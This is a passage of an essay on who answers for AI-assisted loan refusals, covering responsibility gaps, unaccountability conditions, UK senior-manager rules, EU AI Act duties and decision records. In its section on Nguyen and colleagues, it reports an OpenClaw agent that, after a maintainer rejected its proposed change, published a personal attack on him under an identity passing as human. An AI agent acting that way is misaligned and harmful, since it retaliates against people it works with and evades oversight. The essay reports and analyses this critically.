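The second barrier is the habit of treating software errors, or "bugs", as natural hazards. This excuse is more plausible for machine learning than it was for older software, because even a good model misclassifies some cases. If developers promise a tumour detector with 94% accuracy and it achieves 94%, they can describe every wrong diagnosis as expected. But people chose to accept a 6% error rate and decided what would happen to the patients who were misdiagnosed.

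People can also blame the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet helped cause the death but intended nothing. Cooper and colleagues point out that a company can alternate between two excuses. It can say the model performed within its specification and, if a critic rejects that as an answer to an individual harm, call the case a bug. If the critic rejects that too, the company can return to the first excuse.

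The remaining barrier is ownership without liability, in which companies claim strong property rights in their software but disclaim liability for what it does. Besides relying on the contract terms mentioned earlier, a provider may cite trade secrets to keep out independent auditors. It may also blame users for misusing the product, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving system.

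All four barriers can prevent the applicant from holding anyone accountable, even if someone was plainly negligent. They can also weaken over time. Cooper and colleagues point out that researchers could have treated unfair discrimination by algorithms as an unavoidable statistical error, but most of them attributed it to biased training data and began correcting for it. A developer who ignores such discrimination now has a much weaker excuse.

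### An organisation can answer

Most of these arguments are about whether an individual is responsible, but the lender itself could be. Some philosophers hold that organisations can be agents in their own right, because they have procedures for setting aims, gathering information and acting that don't belong to any one member. Danaher reports that Christian List, who has written on the agency and responsibility of groups, has suggested that some AI systems might bear a form of responsibility in a similar way. Applying the idea to the lender doesn't require accepting that suggestion about AI.

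The lender as a whole may meet Matthias's two conditions, knowledge and control, even when no individual could have foreseen or prevented the outcome. The purchasing team knows how the provider tested the model, the credit team knows which borrowers repaid, and the officer knows what was in the file. No employee knows all of this, but the lender can combine the information. It also has control, since it chose the model and set the cut-off, and it can switch the model off and reopen the refusal.

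A company can give reasons through its staff, respond to questions, change a decision and pay for a mistake, whether or not it can feel guilty. A sceptic might object that a company has no conscience and that blaming it is shorthand for blaming people inside it. That may be right about blame, but it matters less for accountability. A stronger worry is that individuals will hide behind the company. The lender would therefore have to name someone with enough information and authority to speak for it.

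*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether someone could close a responsibility gap simply by declaring that they take responsibility. If a chief executive did this, her declaration could at least identify a person and perhaps commit her to an apology. But she would be accountable only if someone could also question her and she had something to tell them.

*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes an academic reviewer who submits AI-written objections to a paper but cannot evaluate or defend them. The reviewer is formally responsible, but Ye calls the judgement "unowned". Ye proposes that institutions identify the judgements for which a person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to a challenge and see to any correction. A loan refusal is clearly the kind of judgement Ye has in mind. However, this is a position paper with two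 illustrative cases, and it offers no evidence that the proposal works.

It may well be unclear who, if anyone, is to blame for the decision to refuse the applicant, since the engineer, the manager and the officer may each have acted reasonably on what they knew. It is much clearer that the lender should answer for the decision, because it made the decision, has the file and can change the result, whether or not anyone was at fault. How much the law requires the lender to tell her is a separate question.

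### Accountability that no effort can achieve

In *No One to Blame*, Long Hoang Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They draw on the philosopher John Searle's account of institutional roles. A person can become a company director only through an institution's rules, however expert they are at running companies. In their view, being accountable is the same kind of status. Institutions give it to actors whom they expect to justify their conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences, and better explanations can't create such an actor if none is available.

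The researchers searched an academic database for work on AI or algorithms that used words such as "unaccountable". After screening 472 results and following up citations, they analysed 15 papers. They then reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 of them technical, 7 legal and 7 working on the social side of the technology. They identified 20 conditions in nine categories. Two conditions came only from the interviews. One was practitioners' lack of contact with the standards meant for them, which appeared in 20 passages.

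Finally, they applied the list to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision. They used its documentation, a security analysis and a report of an incident earlier in 2026. In that incident, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python software library. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent had a blog and accounts under an identity that passed for human, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments sided with the agent.

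The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions. The table puts their findings in plain words, and its last column covers whether the invented lender could remove each condition from its own lending.

| Category | Condition | OpenClaw | Could the lender remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Teams in one organisation share responsibility until nobody has it | Found | Yes, by naming an owner |
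| | Responsibility spreads across suppliers and users | Found | Partly, with the provider's agreement |
| | Models or agents train or create others | Found | Yes, by not using such systems |
| | Powerful companies escape the rules | Found | No |
| Sanction incapacity | The AI is not a legal person | Found | No |
| | The AI is not a natural person | Found | No |
| | People assume, without examining it, that nobody can sanction the AI | Found | Yes, by examining the assumption |
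| Regulatory gap | The law is unclear or contested | Found | No |
| | Staff don't know or use the standards | Found | Yes, by training them |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain an output | Found | Partly, by buying a simpler model |
| | Nobody can trace an outcome to its source | Found | Partly, with the provider's records |
| Moral incapacity | The AI cannot understand or learn from consequences | Found | No |
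| Temporal rationalisation | The system outpaces human oversight | Found | Yes, by limiting its pace |
| | Oversight decays as systems and staff change | Found | Yes, by retesting and keeping old versions |
| Accountability displacement | Actors shift blame to others | Found | Yes, in its own conduct |
| | People defer to the AI | Not detected | Partly |
| | People treat the AI as a person | Found | Yes, by presenting it as software |
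| | The person formally responsible cannot intervene | Found | Yes, by giving them authority |
| Ideological rationalisation | People call AI inevitable or too complex to govern | Not detected | Yes, in its own statements |
| Economic-driven prioritisation | Profit or speed comes before accountability | Not detected | Partly, since competition remains |

On this sorting, the lender could remove ten conditions itself and reduce five more. That is hard to reconcile with the everyday sense of "unachievable", but Nguyen and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean that no effort within the existing arrangement can achieve accountability. For example, if nobody at the lender is in charge of the model, officers won't make anyone answerable for it however hard they work, though the lender could quickly appoint someone.

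The researchers accept this and place the conditions along a continuum by how hard they are to change. Confused responsibilities inside one organisation are near the easy end, because existing measures can fix them. An AI system's inability to experience punishment or remorse is at the far end, because no rule can change it. Most conditions fall between the two and require new laws or incentives that powerful companies may resist. The strong claim is therefore true of a few conditions, and for the others it is more useful to ask who has the power to change the arrangement.

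Three of the five conditions that the lender cannot remove are that the model isn't a legal person, isn't a human being and cannot learn from a reprimand. These facts are also true of a spreadsheet, and they would leave nobody to answer to the applicant only if the lender proposed that the model should do so. For such cases, Nguyen and colleagues suggest making people liable or restricting the system's use.

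Unclear law and market power are more serious limits. A small lender may be unable to make a dominant provider reveal how it calculates a score. The lender could switch providers or go back to lending without a model, but either might be expensive, and neither would make the dominant provider more accountable to everyone else.

The number of conditions found, 17 out of 20 for OpenClaw, doesn't measure how unaccountable a system is. Any software would show the three conditions about the nature of AI, so finding them reveals little about OpenClaw in particular. The researchers describe OpenClaw as the most autonomous agent with public documentation, so a high count was likely, and they have not yet tried the list on a credit-scoring system. A search for papers about unaccountability will also tend to find reasons for it. The list is still a sensible set of questions for a deployer to ask.

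In the OpenClaw incident, a person was running the agent, but the maintainer had no way to find out who. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the usual concept of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The distinction helps here because being unable to identify a responsible person is a different problem from nobody having had control. A rule tying each agent's accounts to a known operator would have given the maintainer somebody to question, even if it left open how far that person was to blame. The refused applicant doesn't have this problem, because the lender's name is on the letter.

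### When an agent decides without approval

Suppose the lender now lets an AI agent handle applications from start to finish. The agent asks for documents, consults credit databases, decides, and sends the letter, and no officer approves individual cases. Busuioc's account has two levels, one for the model and one for what a person did with its output. The second level no longer applies, so the lender has to explain instead why it let the agent decide and what limits it set.

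Matthias's argument is stronger here than it was for the frozen scoring model. The agent may choose which documents to request and which databases to search, and it might handle the same application differently a second time. It may also pass work to other agents, perhaps run by other companies. The lender's staff would find it harder to foresee a particular refusal, and no employee would have made it, so a bad refusal is more likely to be nobody's fault.

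In their opinion article *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) blame some of the confusion on the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at every step. Moral philosophers in the tradition of Kant use it for a rational being's capacity to give itself moral law, which no current AI system has. If an agent deletes a company's live database, someone defined the permissions that allowed the deletion and someone authorised the agent's use. Saying that the agent acted autonomously draws attention away from those decisions.

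They also maintain that no individual fully controls what such agents do, which is compatible with the point about permissions. A manager who gives an agent the power to refuse loans can answer for granting that power and for the checks placed on it, even if she could not have predicted what the agent would do with a particular application.

Speed is another difficulty, though how much it matters depends on the work. The OpenClaw agent went from a rejected proposal to a published attack before anyone could intervene. The lender receives about 190 applications a week and decides how often staff review the agent's decisions. If they review a good sample every day, they may catch a common error after a few dozen cases, but if they review once a quarter, it could affect about 2,500.

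If an agent refused the applicant, the lender might have less to tell her because it could not reconstruct why. This is more likely if several agents contributed and nobody kept their intermediate steps. The lender would then have to answer for using a system whose decisions it cannot explain. It could also withdraw the refusal and have an officer make a new decision on the application.

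## How to decide who answers, to whom and for what

The lender has to decide which people will answer the applicant and what each should be able to explain. Organisations often leave this unclear. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, finds that hospitals and their suppliers do not always settle who is responsible for buying, checking, monitoring and correcting clinical AI. Healthcare staff who took part in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* did not know whether the clinician, the hospital, the developer or the licensing body would be responsible if an AI-influenced decision harmed a patient. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on hospital AI, cites a case in which radiologists had the job of diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who was responsible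 for 12 missed diagnoses.

### Six questions, starting with the purpose

The lender can work through the six questions that Williams and colleagues use: why it wants an account, then how, who, to whom, for what and by which standard. They took five from Bovens and others and added "how", meaning the mechanism. "Why" comes first because the purpose limits the sensible answers to the rest. The table below uses "prevention" for the purpose that Williams and colleagues call better incentives, which for the lender mostly means preventing a repeat.

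Suppose the lender discovers that its model underrates people with short employment histories, and that the applicant is one of them. The lender's answers would depend on their purpose.

| | Compensation | Punishment | Prevention | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How? | Court claim or ombudsman complaint | Action by a regulator or prosecutor | Internal review | Public report with an outside audit |
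| Who? | The lender, which refused her and can pay | Whoever broke a rule, whether the lender or a manager | The people who can change the model or its use | The chief executive or the board |
| To whom? | The applicant | The state | Senior managers and the board | Applicants and the public |
| For what? | Her loss, such as dearer credit elsewhere | The breach | How the error arose and why nobody noticed | The pattern across all refusals |
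| By which standard? | The legal test for her claim | The rule, including any requirement of fault | Good professional practice | The law and the lender's own promises |

Williams and colleagues don't rank the purposes, which can conflict. A manager who expects punishment has good reason to withhold the details that prevention depends on. For this reason, air accident investigators keep their inquiries separate from those that assign blame. The lender could do the same with its internal review, although it can't promise the manager that a regulator will never ask for the notes.

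Using one process for every purpose is also risky. Williams and colleagues cite Jonathan Koppell's study of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names. Koppell coined the term "multiple accountabilities disorder" for organisations that never specify which kind of accountability they mean and may end up "pleasing no one while trying to please everyone". The lender would do better to go through the questions separately for each purpose.

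The list leaves out what the applicant probably wants, which is for the lender to look at her application again. Compensation comes closest, since it also puts right what happened to one person, but anyone with money can pay it, while a new decision has to come from someone with the power to grant the loan. The lender should therefore add correction as a fifth purpose.

Robert Behn, whom Williams and colleagues also cite, thought that organisations have to answer for finances and fairness more often than for performance or abuse of power, because the first two are easier to check. The lender can easily check whether officers followed its credit policy. It is much harder to find out how many good applicants it turned away, because people who never got a loan never had the chance to repay it. An allocation of accountability that covers only what is easy to check would leave out the applicant's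 main complaint.

### A test for naming someone

Once the lender knows what it needs an account for, it can choose people who meet three conditions. The person must have the authority to change or stop the use of the AI, have access to the evidence, and face consequences if her account is inadequate. The last condition comes from Bovens's definition of accountability. Hill (2026) argues for the other two in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*. According to Hill, whoever approves a commitment must be able to see the relevant uncertainty and have a real opportunity to "alter, limit or refuse the action", so a signature alone is not enough.

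Each condition can become a question with a checkable answer. Could she switch the model off tomorrow without asking anyone? Could she produce the model version, the test results and the applicant's file within a week? Would failing to explain a bad run of refusals affect her pay, her job or her standing with a regulator?

A loan officer can answer for a single loan but not for the model, which she can't switch off. The data scientist who tests the model has the evidence but may have no say in whether the lender uses it. An outside ethics adviser might have neither authority nor anything to lose. When someone isn't in a position to answer, the lender can either supply what is missing or narrow what she answers for. The loan officer, for example, can fairly answer for how she handled the applicant's file, but not for how much weight the model gives to employment history.

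An executive needs to know a model's main assumptions and known limits, but she doesn't need to master the mathematics. Hill thinks it would be neither feasible nor very informative for her to reconstruct everything the model did. The assumptions and limits are easily lost as information passes up to the board. For example, the provider might warn in its test report that the model predicts defaults well for people with at least two years in a job, but that results for everyone else are uncertain. An analyst shortens this to "performs well, with some uncertainty", and whoever writes the board paper calls the model "validated". Hill calls this loss "qualification attrition" and says it can happen even if everybody does a competent job. The article is theoretical, so it can't show how often this happens, but copying the warning word for word into the board paper would cost the lender almost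 nothing.

### Owners without authority

Authority is probably the easiest of the three conditions to fake. The lender could give a mid-level manager the title of model owner and leave every real decision with someone else. She would then have to explain refusals she had no power to prevent, in place of the person who could have prevented them.

The minutes of the lender's risk committee may show this. Suppose the model owner reports in January that the model seems to underrate short employment histories. If the minutes for the next six months record only that the committee "noted" her report, she could raise the problem but not act on it, and nobody wrote down why the model stayed in use. Hill describes two similar failures: a recommendation takes effect by default, or the record names who signed but not the grounds they accepted.

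Budgets can also show who has control. The model owner may be responsible for testing but need the head of lending to approve $40,000 for an independent test. The head of lending then controls the testing, even if the organisation chart assigns it to the model owner, and has a reason to refuse the money if his bonus depends on quick decisions.

Past decisions to stop the model are the best evidence of who has the authority to stop it. An auditor can check how long suspension took after the owner asked and who approved it. If nobody has ever asked, perhaps because the model has worked well, the lender could hold a drill in which the owner orders it off at a quiet time. If the IT department wants a director's signature first, the director has the authority and should be the named owner. The drill would also show whether the officers can still process applications without a score. If they can't,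 the owner has little practical power to stop the model.

### One owner or several

Shared ownership has advantages, because few people understand credit, statistics and discrimination law equally well, and a group may notice what one person misses. But it recreates the problem of many hands inside the lender.

A British parliamentary commission considered this problem after the 2008 financial crisis. It found in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making", and concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". This led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

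The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes a regime in which regulators must approve people before they take the most senior roles. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map of who manages what. Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to control their part of the business and keep it within the rules, and regulators can act against them personally if they don't. Firms themselves check every year that a wider group of risk-taking staff are fit for their jobs.

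The regime therefore provides exposure directly and ties authority to a named person. It provides access to evidence only indirectly, because a manager who may have to prove she took reasonable steps will want to see the test results.

Britain's financial regulators do not plan separate rules for AI because they think the existing ones cover it, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The firm also doubts that a senior manager could avoid responsibility by blaming whoever runs IT or risk management, so each should expect to answer for AI tools in her own area. It is less clear what steps would count as reasonable for a manager to take. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, give practical guidance by the end of the year, Linklaters reports. The FCA's *AI in financial services*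 (2026) followed in October with examples of good and poor practice. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA reminded firms using AI agents, and their senior managers, that they keep all their obligations.

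The evidence on the regime's effects is encouraging but fairly weak. In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms thought the regime had changed behaviour for the better. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered about 120 firms, under 10% of those the PRA regulates. Sample size is the smaller problem, since 120 representative firms would be enough to estimate a figure of 95% to within about four percentage points. The larger problem is that firms were telling their own regulator what they thought of its rules, and the PRA itself advised caution for this reason.

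A survey of bank staff by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, is more independent. The share who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime, and the mix of staff surveyed changed over the period.

Formal consequences were rare. In about four and a half years, firms notified the PRA of 16 cases in which they had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules. With about 7,850 senior management roles, that is roughly one case a year for every 2,200 roles. The PRA had opened investigations into 26 people since January 2016, but the enforcement cases up to then mostly concerned older standards. Firms also cut pay after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the data didn't show that the regime had increased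 such cuts. The regime may work mainly by making people clearer about their jobs and more careful in them. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

None of these figures measures whether customers got better decisions, and none is about AI. The evaluation also left out firms that only the FCA regulates, which would include the invented lender if it were British and not a bank. The regime has drawbacks as well. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Treasury Committee apparently heard that unclear personal liability may be discouraging some firms from using AI. The government and both regulators want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms*, and the first changes took effect in April 2026.

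Still, the case for naming individuals is stronger than the case for leaving a committee to share responsibility for everything. The PRA says that individual accountability can't replace the board's responsibility for overseeing the firm, and most of those it consulted thought that individual and collective accountability worked well together. The lender could combine them by giving each duty one owner and making the board jointly responsible for checking that the duties cover everything.

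### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

Some duties have to fall on the provider, which the lender's board doesn't control. If the lender operated in the EU, the EU AI Act of 2024 would give each company substantial duties, because it classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

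The provider's duties are about the product. It must manage the model's risks, check the quality of the training data, test the model's accuracy, build in automatic logging and write technical documentation. It must also give the lender instructions that explain what the model is for and where it performs poorly, and keep monitoring the model after the sale.

As the deployer, the lender must follow the instructions for use, monitor how the model performs, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system. It must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so an owner in name only wouldn't satisfy the Act. Before first using the system for credit scoring, it must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. If the lender has reason to think that the model presents a risk to people's health, safety or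 rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The lender must also explain the AI's role in a refusal if the applicant asks.

A deployer takes on the provider's duties in any of three situations. One is when it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, for example if the lender renamed the model and presented it as its own. In this case, the two companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently. Another situation is when the deployer substantially modifies a high-risk system. The lender would probably become the provider if it retrained the model on its own past loans in a way that the provider's original assessment had not foreseen, but probably not if it moved the cut-off within a range that the instructions allow.

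The last situation is the easiest to get into by accident. A deployer becomes the provider if it changes an ordinary system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Suppose the lender pays for a general-purpose chatbot to draft emails, and a team starts asking it to rate applicants' creditworthiness. The lender now has a provider's duties for a system it didn't build and can't inspect. The original provider must normally cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

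### Getting evidence from the provider

Even when the law is clear about which organisation owes an explanation, that organisation often lacks the evidence to give one. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, by Piernot and Ana Jankov (November 2026), attributes this to the number of companies involved. The deployer, the software supplier, the cloud company and the maker of an underlying model may each hold part of the record. Business software often logs an AI service's inputs and outputs but omits the model version, settings, thresholds and any later processing that shaped the result. Suppliers also update the models they host, so a system that a company tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

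O’Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* that the FCA is concerned about dependence on suppliers. The FCA also called it a "challenge" for firms to judge whether a supplier's use of AI fits their own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*.

The hypothetical lender avoids part of this by running its own copy of a frozen model. But it has never seen the training data, and it knows only what the provider chose to say about its tests in a sales document. It needs to secure the rest in the contract before it pays, while it can still choose another provider.

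The contract should first require the system to log the inputs, the model version, the score, the cut-off and any adjustment made after scoring for each application. The lender should own these records and keep them for as long as an applicant can complain or sue, which may be years longer than the Act's six months. The records should remain readable after the contract ends.

The provider could also promise the lender 30 days' notice of any update, with test results for the old and new versions, and let the lender postpone the update. It should keep each old version working so that the lender can rerun past applications.

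Audit access would let the lender, its auditor or a regulator test the model and read the technical documentation, under a confidentiality agreement if trade secrets are a concern. The right should cover questions the parties did not foresee when they signed the contract, such as how many people with short employment histories were in the training data. The provider may have bought that data from someone else, so it needs the same rights against its own suppliers.

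Finally, the provider should promise to help with complaints. It could name a contact and agree to answer technical questions within ten working days, so that the lender can meet its own deadline for replying to the applicant. Otherwise the lender's questions may wait in a general support queue behind unrelated requests.

A small lender may not get all of this from a large provider. Hill advises that when evidence is missing, reducing the scope of a commitment or making it easier to reverse may be more defensible than writing more documents about it. The lender could use the score only to approve loans quickly and have officers decide all other applications without seeing the score. It would save less time than intended, but it could explain its refusals without the provider's help.

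### The lender's allocation

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* suggests requiring hospitals to document the whole chain of responsibility before using a clinical AI system. The document would name who is responsible for development, local testing, monitoring, training and incident review, who may suspend the system, and where responsibility passes from one party to another. The same approach suits the lender.

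| Role | Answers for | To whom | With what evidence | Can change or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | How she handled the file and why she followed or rejected the recommendation | Head of lending | Her note, the documents she opened, the time she spent | The decision on one loan |
| Head of lending | The cut-off, the officers' training and workload, and the reply to the applicant | The applicant, the board and the regulator | Refusal rates, complaints, results of blind trials | The cut-off, the use of recommendations and any refusal |
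| Model owner | Whether the model works for this lender's applicants | Head of lending and the board's risk committee | Test results by group, version history, change notices | The model, by suspending it |
| Board | The choice to use a model, the division of duties and the money for them | Shareholders, the regulator and the courts | Minutes with reservations left in, budgets, audit reports | The whole arrangement |
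| Provider (the vendor) | The model's design, its training data and the claims made when selling it | The lender under the contract, and regulators where the law gives it duties | Technical documentation, data records, test results | The model's design and future versions |

Either the head of lending or the model owner can stop the model. This overlap is deliberate, because applicants lose loans if a faulty model keeps running, whereas the lender loses only some time if the model is stopped by mistake. Restarting it should require both of them to agree.

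Only the head of lending answers to the applicant directly. The applicant shouldn't have to work out whether her problem began with the officer, the cut-off or the training data, nor should she have to write to a software provider she has never heard of. Whether a court would also let her bring a claim against the provider is a separate question.

A single warning sign can require several people to act at once. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* says that a medical device's manufacturer, deployer and regulator have different obligations when the same signal appears. It proposes triggers, fixed in advance, that apply even if no forum has asked a question. The lender might choose as its trigger a rise of five percentage points in refusals of people with short employment histories. The model owner would then have two weeks to test the model,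 the head of lending would decide whether officers should keep seeing its recommendations, and the provider would check its training data.

The applicant's problem falls between two rows of the table. The provider knows that its training data included few people like her, but not how many such people apply to this lender. The model owner knows who applies, but not who was in the training data. Both can do everything in their own rows and still miss the error, unless the lender makes the model owner responsible for comparing its applicants with the training data and the contract entitles the model owner to the provider's figures.

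## What records and explanations an accountable organisation needs

The head of lending now has to answer the applicant's letter. She can support her answer only with records made at the time, and those records have to cover more than the model. If the lender's purchasing team ignored a warning about short employment histories, nobody could learn that from the model's weights.

### Records from purchase to complaint

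Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, took the idea of reviewability from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. Judges usually examine how an official made a decision rather than whether the outcome was right. They ask whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, had the facts right, and made the decision personally instead of delegating it. They can do this without knowing what the official was thinking. Cobbe and colleagues think a reviewer can treat a model in much the same way, by examining which factors the designer chose, what data went in and how staff used the result. They propose looking at the whole process in this way, but not holding private companies to the legal standards for public bodies.

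They divide that process into four stages, each with its own records. The first is commissioning, in which the organisation defines the problem, assesses the likely effects and buys the system. The lender would keep its business case, the minutes approving the purchase, the impact assessment and a note of any changes made as a result of the assessment.

Most records of model building belong to the provider. They cover where the training data came from, how the team cleaned it, which models it tried and rejected, how it tested the final one and what it meant by "fair". Even a small choice by an engineer, such as treating a missing employment date as zero months in the job, affects everyone who left that box blank.

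The decision-making stage includes staff training and working procedures, each individual decision, and what the organisation does afterwards, such as sending a letter or checking a month's refusals for bias. Cobbe and colleagues insist that records of this stage must show what actually happened. A manual instruction to read bank statements, for example, is not evidence that a particular officer read them.

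Investigation, the last stage, covers audits and disclosures. The lender would record an auditor's findings and its own response. It would also record what it told each outsider and when, so that it doesn't give the applicant one account and the regulator another.

Recording everything would be a mistake because it would create a large store of sensitive personal data in which a reviewer might never find the relevant page. Cobbe and colleagues want records that are relevant to the people likely to ask for them, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. They also describe "unwitting opacity", in which staff keep no record because it never occurs to them that anyone will need it. This is probably the lender's main risk, since few people think of a purchasing meeting as part of a loan decision. Cobbe and colleagues did not test their proposed framework in an organisation.

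### The record of one decision

Suppose the officer refused the applicant on 12 February. A usable record might look like this.

| What to record | The applicant's case | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | 14 months in her job (application form); debt payments of $1,050 on a monthly income of $3,000 (credit agency and payslip) | Whether the facts were right |
| Model version and settings | Version 4.2, with a cut-off of 580 | Whether a rerun gives the same score |
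| Output | A score of 540 and a recommendation to refuse | Whether the lender described the output correctly |
| What the officer saw | The score and recommendation at the top of the screen, with no warning about short employment histories | Whether she had any reason to doubt the score |
| What she did and why | Opened the bank statements and refused: "short time in job, little left each month after debts" | Whether she looked at evidence of her own |
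| Time | Opened the file at 10:41 and the statements at 10:45, wrote the reason at 10:57, refused at 10:58 | The order of events |

The fourth row is the easiest to forget. An ordinary system log contains the score but not the layout of the screen. If the lender adds a warning about short employment histories in April, a reviewer in June might assume the officer saw it in February and ignored it. The lender can store each version of the screen once and note which version the officer used, rather than keep a screenshot of every case.

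The times matter mainly because they show when the officer recorded her reason. A reason she typed at 10:57 is much better evidence than one she wrote in June, after a complaint and a conversation with the legal department.

If an AI agent handled the whole application, the lender would need a longer record, because there might be no single screen or moment of decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from the source data to the effect of the action, with an entry for each handoff between agents. The lender's chain would include every document the agent requested and every database it searched.

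A complete record can still be useless to an outsider. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) describes a study by the sociologists Harold Garfinkel and Egon Bittner of a psychiatric clinic in California in the 1950s. Most of the clinic's files seemed to lack important information, but the staff could read them easily because they knew the patients, their colleagues and the clinic's routines. An officer's note such as "thin file, usual concerns" would have the same defect. The lender could find such notes by asking someone from outside the lending team to reconstruct a few decisions each month from the records alone.

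The Colorado General Assembly requires deployers to keep, for at least three years after a decision, the records they need to show compliance. The EU AI Act's period for logs is six months.

### How record-keeping changes the work

Records also affect the work they describe. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) builds on Philip Agre's observation in the 1990s that organisations rearranged tasks so that computers could track them. One of the paper's examples is office attendance. When employers began counting taps of an entry card, some employees tapped in, had a coffee and went home. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours.

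To see whether something similar happens with records about algorithms, the researchers surveyed 100 people who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems. They first recruited 400 professionals with software experience through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, then invited those who qualified until 100 had responded. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less.

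Most respondents (88%) said that people inside the organisation, most often managers, helped decide what to record, while 16% said that outsiders were mainly responsible. Organisations kept records mostly for internal purposes, to monitor or improve the performance of the system (74%) and of staff (47%). Only 31% of respondents mentioned legal compliance. A forum that asks for records will therefore often receive material designed to answer managers' questions.

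Of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 thought the changes were positive, and some described colleagues becoming more careful. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit.

The survey can't show how common evasion is among lenders, because the sample is small, the respondents were reporting on their own workplaces, and people who falsify records don't usually tell their colleagues. It does show that a record may look orderly because someone altered it.

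This affects the evidence that Colorado's rules encourage organisations to keep. Once officers know that 20 minutes on a file counts as a proper review, they can leave the file open for that long without reading it. The log will look the same as before but will be weaker evidence that a review took place. The lender could instead require each note to mention something from the file that the model did not use, and have an auditor compare a sample of notes with the documents. An officer could fake that too, but she would have to read the file to do it. The system should also keep the earlier version of any entry that someone changes. If managers use the same timings to reward the fastest officers, reviews are likely to get shorter.

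### What the law entitles the applicant to know

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this included an explanation of one's own case, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information didn't match the profile behind the refusal. The expert it appointed thought that, to let her check the explanation, Dun & Bradstreet should give her the data, the mathematical formula,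 the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores.

The EU court instead held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex the company's system was. It also held that a complex formula or a description of every step would not be concise or intelligible enough to count. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

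Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that the information was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The same procedure applies to other people's data, so the applicant can't demand a list of their scores to check her own, but a judge can examine such a list.

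All of this applies only if the decision is automated under Article 22. If the lender's officers really study the files, the applicant may have a right to see her data but not to this explanation, unless the score itself counts as the decision under the SCHUFA ruling.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act would fill much of that gap, because it is not limited to solely automated decisions. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, including credit scoring, if they significantly affect someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. It does not define "main elements", so it is unclear whether the lender could cite only "your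 income and employment history" or would have to explain how each counted.

Under both European laws, she has to ask. In Colorado, the lender must write to her within 30 days of the decision, describe it and the AI's role in plain language, and tell her how to correct her data and request human review. She can also ask for the system's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of data it used. The lender may withhold a trade secret if it tells her it has done so. This leaves her with more work than the European procedure does, because nobody independent examines the secret unless someone pursues the matter.

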